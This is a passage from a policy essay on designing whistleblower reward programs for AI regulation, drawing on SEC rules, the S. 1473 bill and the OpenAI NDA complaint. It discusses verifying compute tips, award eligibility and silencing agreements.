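| Power records | When the cluster was busy | Any other heavy computing |

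Job logs are the best place to start, because they can connect the chips to a particular model. Suppose the engineer reports that 16,000 chips trained one model for 65 days, but the developer recorded only enough compute for 16 days. The reviewers could ask for the logs for days 17 to 65. If the logs show the same job, the cloud invoices should show about 25 million chip-hours rather than 6 million. A forger would have to make matching changes to the logs, the dated copies and the developer's accounts, and couldn't easily alter a cloud provider's records.

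But the developer could delete the logs. The FDA told its inspectors at Ranbaxy to collect documents on the day they asked for them, and an AI regulator should do the same. A good tip makes this possible by naming the job and the system that holds its log.

The reviewers should include someone who has run a large training cluster and knows what a normal crash looks like. They also need a specialist in detecting altered computer files, an accountant who can trace chip payments, and someone who knows which computing counts under the law. People who have run large clusters can earn far more at the companies they would investigate. An agency could hire them as part-time consultants, but many would own shares in a developer or hope to work for one.

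A tip about a safety test that nobody ran takes less engineering work to check. The reviewers can ask for the test's raw output and interview the people who supposedly produced it.

### Secrets and spies

A developer's logs may be on the same systems as its most valuable secrets. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and a spy caught copying the weights could claim to be a whistleblower. A foreign government could also break into the agency's files or set up a fake site for tips.

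The engineer doesn't need the weights to prove how long a run lasted. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company and its inspectors agree in advance on what a protected whistleblower may share. She could describe the possible violation and give the inspectors enough information to investigate it, but could send them models, data or code only through technology that keeps the contents confidential, such as the jointly supervised computer in Baker and colleagues' design.

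Limiting what whistleblowers may take makes it easier to distinguish reporting from theft, but it also helps a dishonest developer, which keeps the evidence. A program could let a whistleblower copy the false filing and the few pages of logs that contradict it, but forbid her to take weights or source code. Safety test results are harder to handle, since the results of a biological weapons test could be dangerous. Whistleblowers should describe those results and let cleared officials collect them.

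A reward program needs a firm rule on evidence obtained through a crime. The SEC doesn't give credit for information if an American court finds that the whistleblower broke criminal law to get it. S. 1473 has a similar bar, but in the version the U.S. Senate passed, the exceptions for compliance staff override it. Under a literal reading, a hacker could steal a company's records, send them to its chief legal officer, wait 120 days and then qualify for an award. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Commerce could still refuse to pay, but legislators who copy the bill for AI records should remove that override.

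Developers will also want to cut off a suspected whistleblower's access to their systems. The SEC charged Hansen, an executive at NS8, with obstructing a whistleblower after he restricted an employee's computer access and monitored the employee's activity. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that these steps hadn't stopped the employee from talking to the SEC and were a reasonable way to keep the company's data from private parties and the press, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Commissioner Dissent Highlights Challenges In Responding To Whistleblowers*.

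Her argument is stronger at an AI developer, where one employee may be able to reach weights worth billions of dollars. But cutting off the engineer's access could hide the logs and end her career. An agency could allow a developer to block her access to weights if it kept her pay and duties as similar as possible and preserved every log she had mentioned. It would still be hard to tell whether the company had blocked her to prevent theft or to avoid exposure.

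### Who should be eligible?

| Person | SEC | S. 1473 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer or internal auditor | Usually no, but yes after 120 days | Much the same |
| Someone who took part in the violation | Yes, unless convicted, but often for less money | No rule against it |
| Foreign citizen | Yes | Yes, unless personally named on an American sanctions or export blacklist |
| Foreign government employee | No | No rule against it |

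Compliance staff and auditors are already paid to find violations, so Beri and Baker suggest that rewarding them further may be excessive. An auditor who could earn millions from a violation might also prefer not to help the company fix it. But at an AI developer, compliance staff may be the only people outside management who see what the company told the regulator, so excluding them could lose tips that nobody else is able to provide.

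The usual compromise is a 120-day wait after an internal report, which gives an honest company time to correct a record. Under the SEC's rule, the 120 days can also start when the whistleblower receives the information, if the company's legal or compliance chief already knew it. This wait is too long for some AI violations, because a 65-day training run that began on the day of the report would end 55 days before the wait did.

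Both programs waive the waiting period in cases of obstruction or serious financial harm, but not explicitly for physical danger. A program for AI should also waive it for threats to public safety, so that a compliance officer who learns that nobody tested whether a model could help with biological weapons does not have to describe the danger as a loss to investors.

Accomplices are often good witnesses. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases were complicit, and few innocent people at an AI developer may know both the true compute and the reported figure. The SEC pays accomplices, but under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-16 Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, it calculates their awards without counting any sanction that they pay themselves, or that a company pays mainly because of conduct they directed, planned or initiated. An executive who ordered the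 false figure would get nothing from the developer's fine. An analyst who entered it on the executive's orders could still get an award, though probably a reduced one. This distinction seems sensible. S. 1473 doesn't include this rule, and its criteria for setting awards don't mention the whistleblower's guilt.

Foreign nationals should be eligible, since many AI engineers and most witnesses to chip smuggling abroad are not American. Beri and Baker also propose giving them S visas, which let people who help American investigators stay in the country. Foreign officials are a harder case, because a customs officer could expose a smuggling network but an intelligence officer could use the program to damage a rival country's AI companies. The SEC's ban on foreign government employees would exclude both, but it would be safer for tips that contain details of models.

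In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch call for AI whistleblower laws to cover unpaid outside testers as well, noting that a developer can revoke a tester's access if it dislikes what she finds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that covering contractors and third parties costs more, because developers may have to set up additional reporting channels. That cost matters less for rewards than for workplace protections, since the agency can receive outsiders' tips through the same website as everyone else's.

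### Waiting for a bigger award

An award based on a percentage of the fine can make it profitable for a whistleblower to let a violation grow. Suppose a developer files a false safety report every quarter, and the fine is $10 million per report. An employee who exposes the first one gets 30% of the fine, or $3 million. If she waits nine months, there will be four false reports and she could get $12 million.

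The SEC can reduce her percentage for unreasonable delay, but not below 10%. At that minimum she would still receive $4 million, so waiting would pay if nobody else knew about the reports. If there were a 10% chance each month that a colleague would report first and take the whole award, she would have only a 39% chance of still being first after nine months. Waiting would then be worth about $1.5 million on average with the reduction, and $4.6 million without it. The reduction therefore discourages waiting when there are several potential whistleblowers, but it may not in a small team.

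A better rule for AI records would base the award only on violations that occurred before the whistleblower knew about them or during a short reporting period afterward. She could then lose money by waiting but not gain any.

The SEC does enforce its rule against unreasonable delay. In one case it said that "the award could have been higher had this whistleblower not hesitated," according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Reduces Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Award for Unreasonable Delay*. In March 2022 it reduced another late whistleblower's award to $1.25 million, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Awards Whistleblower $1.25 Million, Lowers Award Due to Unreasonable Delay* (2022). But the agency normally hides the percentages, so employees can't tell how much a delay will cost them. S. 1473 only lists timeliness among the things Commerce should consider.

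Some delays in reporting are reasonable. Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award*, officials should consider whether the whistleblower had a legitimate reason to wait. They can also raise an award for "unique hardships," so the SEC takes somewhat more account of a whistleblower's losses than Givati suggests. An AI program would have to decide whether waiting three months for shares to vest is legitimate. The wait is understandable, but the developer could release the model in the meantime.

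At least 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. But few of them could have expected a reward, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly people would report if they could earn more by waiting.

### Agreements that keep employees quiet

A reward is useless to an employee who believes her contract forbids her to claim it. For securities violations, SEC Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *§ 240.21F-17 Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) addresses this problem by barring anyone from impeding a person from contacting the agency's staff about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule has an exception for some information about legal representation.

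The SEC can punish a company for restrictive wording even if that wording has never silenced anyone. Proskauer describes a case in which the SEC penalized a company for a restriction in its compliance manual, although the agency knew of no employee the restriction had kept from speaking.

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements under this rule. They said OpenAI had barred employees from disparaging the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. They also alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up their right to whistleblower awards. Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI the next month to ask whether it had removed the restrictions, how many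 employees had asked to speak to federal authorities and whether the SEC had investigated the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. The company backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. A program that protected only unvested shares would not have covered this threat.

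Current federal bills on AI whistleblowers would make silencing agreements unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this is weaker than banning the agreements, because it helps only someone who has already spoken out and is defending herself. They cite a March 2026 government report that found sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. Under a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, a company breaks the law by imposing the agreement, so the agency can act before any employee takes the risk of speaking out.

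The argument is convincing, but a ban works only if officials enforce it. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty, but Sayidali and colleagues say companies still write such agreements. An AI regulator could require developers to file their standard employment and severance agreements, which a lawyer could check in an afternoon. The regulator would need its own rule, because Rule 21F-17 covers only reports to the SEC about securities violations. That rule should still let developers forbid employees from taking model weights or publishing trade secrets.

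### Agency awards or private suits?

Agency awards are a better fit for AI records than private (qui tam) suits. An agency can fine a developer for a false record without proving that the government lost money, and it can examine secret evidence without giving it to a private party's lawyers and experts. It can also better protect the whistleblower's identity. Agency awards also avoid the constitutional dispute over qui tam suits.

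The drawback is that an agency can choose not to act on a tip. The FDA kept approving Ranbaxy's drugs after it came to believe Thakur, and an AI regulator that had approved a model might be just as reluctant to discover that the developer had deceived it. A government might also protect a national champion. The False Claims Act lets a whistleblower continue a lawsuit without the government, but S. 1473 would give the engineer no way to challenge a finding that her tip is not credible.

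A legislature could let a whistleblower appeal to an inspector general who has access to the same secrets, and require the agency to publish how many tips it rejects and how many it never resolves. An appeal would be weaker than a right to sue, because the inspector general works for the same government as the agency. A right to sue after a long period of inaction would put more pressure on the agency but would bring back the constitutional dispute and the risk to secrets.

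### Anonymity, staffing and advice

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, including large rewards and sanctions, a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people threatened with violence. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers they studied received death threats.

Beri and Baker also recommend allowing anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, with strong cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers had sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Famous cases probably underrepresent anonymous whistleblowers, so Beri and Baker's support for anonymity rests mostly on reasoning about retaliation. An online platform would suit an engineer who can't find a lawyer. It would also make lying safer, so the office should have an encrypted channel for questioning anonymous whistleblowers and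 require a sworn statement before paying them.

They recommend a well-funded office that can process tips properly, mandatory training for employees, and public endorsements from officials and industry leaders. Training would help cluster engineers, who may not know that their employer has to report its compute. But publicity will bring in more weak tips, so the office should hire its reviewers before the publicity starts.

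The most useful proposal for AI may be an advice service that helps people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report. Before an engineer accuses her employer of fraud, an adviser could explain that repeated calculations don't count. The service could also help people under severe stress. In Kesselheim and colleagues' study of drug industry whistleblowers, 13 of the 26 reported stress-related health problems. Advisers will sometimes be wrong, so people should still be able to submit a tip against their advice.

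Some proposals would make reporting harder. Akin Gump's plan, for example, would cap awards at 10% for whistleblowers who skip internal reporting. Reporting internally first gives an honest developer a chance to correct its figures, but it also alerts a dishonest one, which could then change its logs. The SEC instead treats internal reporting as a reason to raise an award, which encourages it without penalizing whistleblowers with good reason to distrust their managers.

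Beri and Baker warn against introducing very large sanctions and rewards all at once, because AI companies might then resist other regulation and cite the generous program as a reason to refuse audits. They suggest expanding the program to more laws over time. A regulator could first reward tips about false statements that reviewers can check against logs, such as dates, chip counts and whether a test took place, and add disputed risk ratings once it has more experience.
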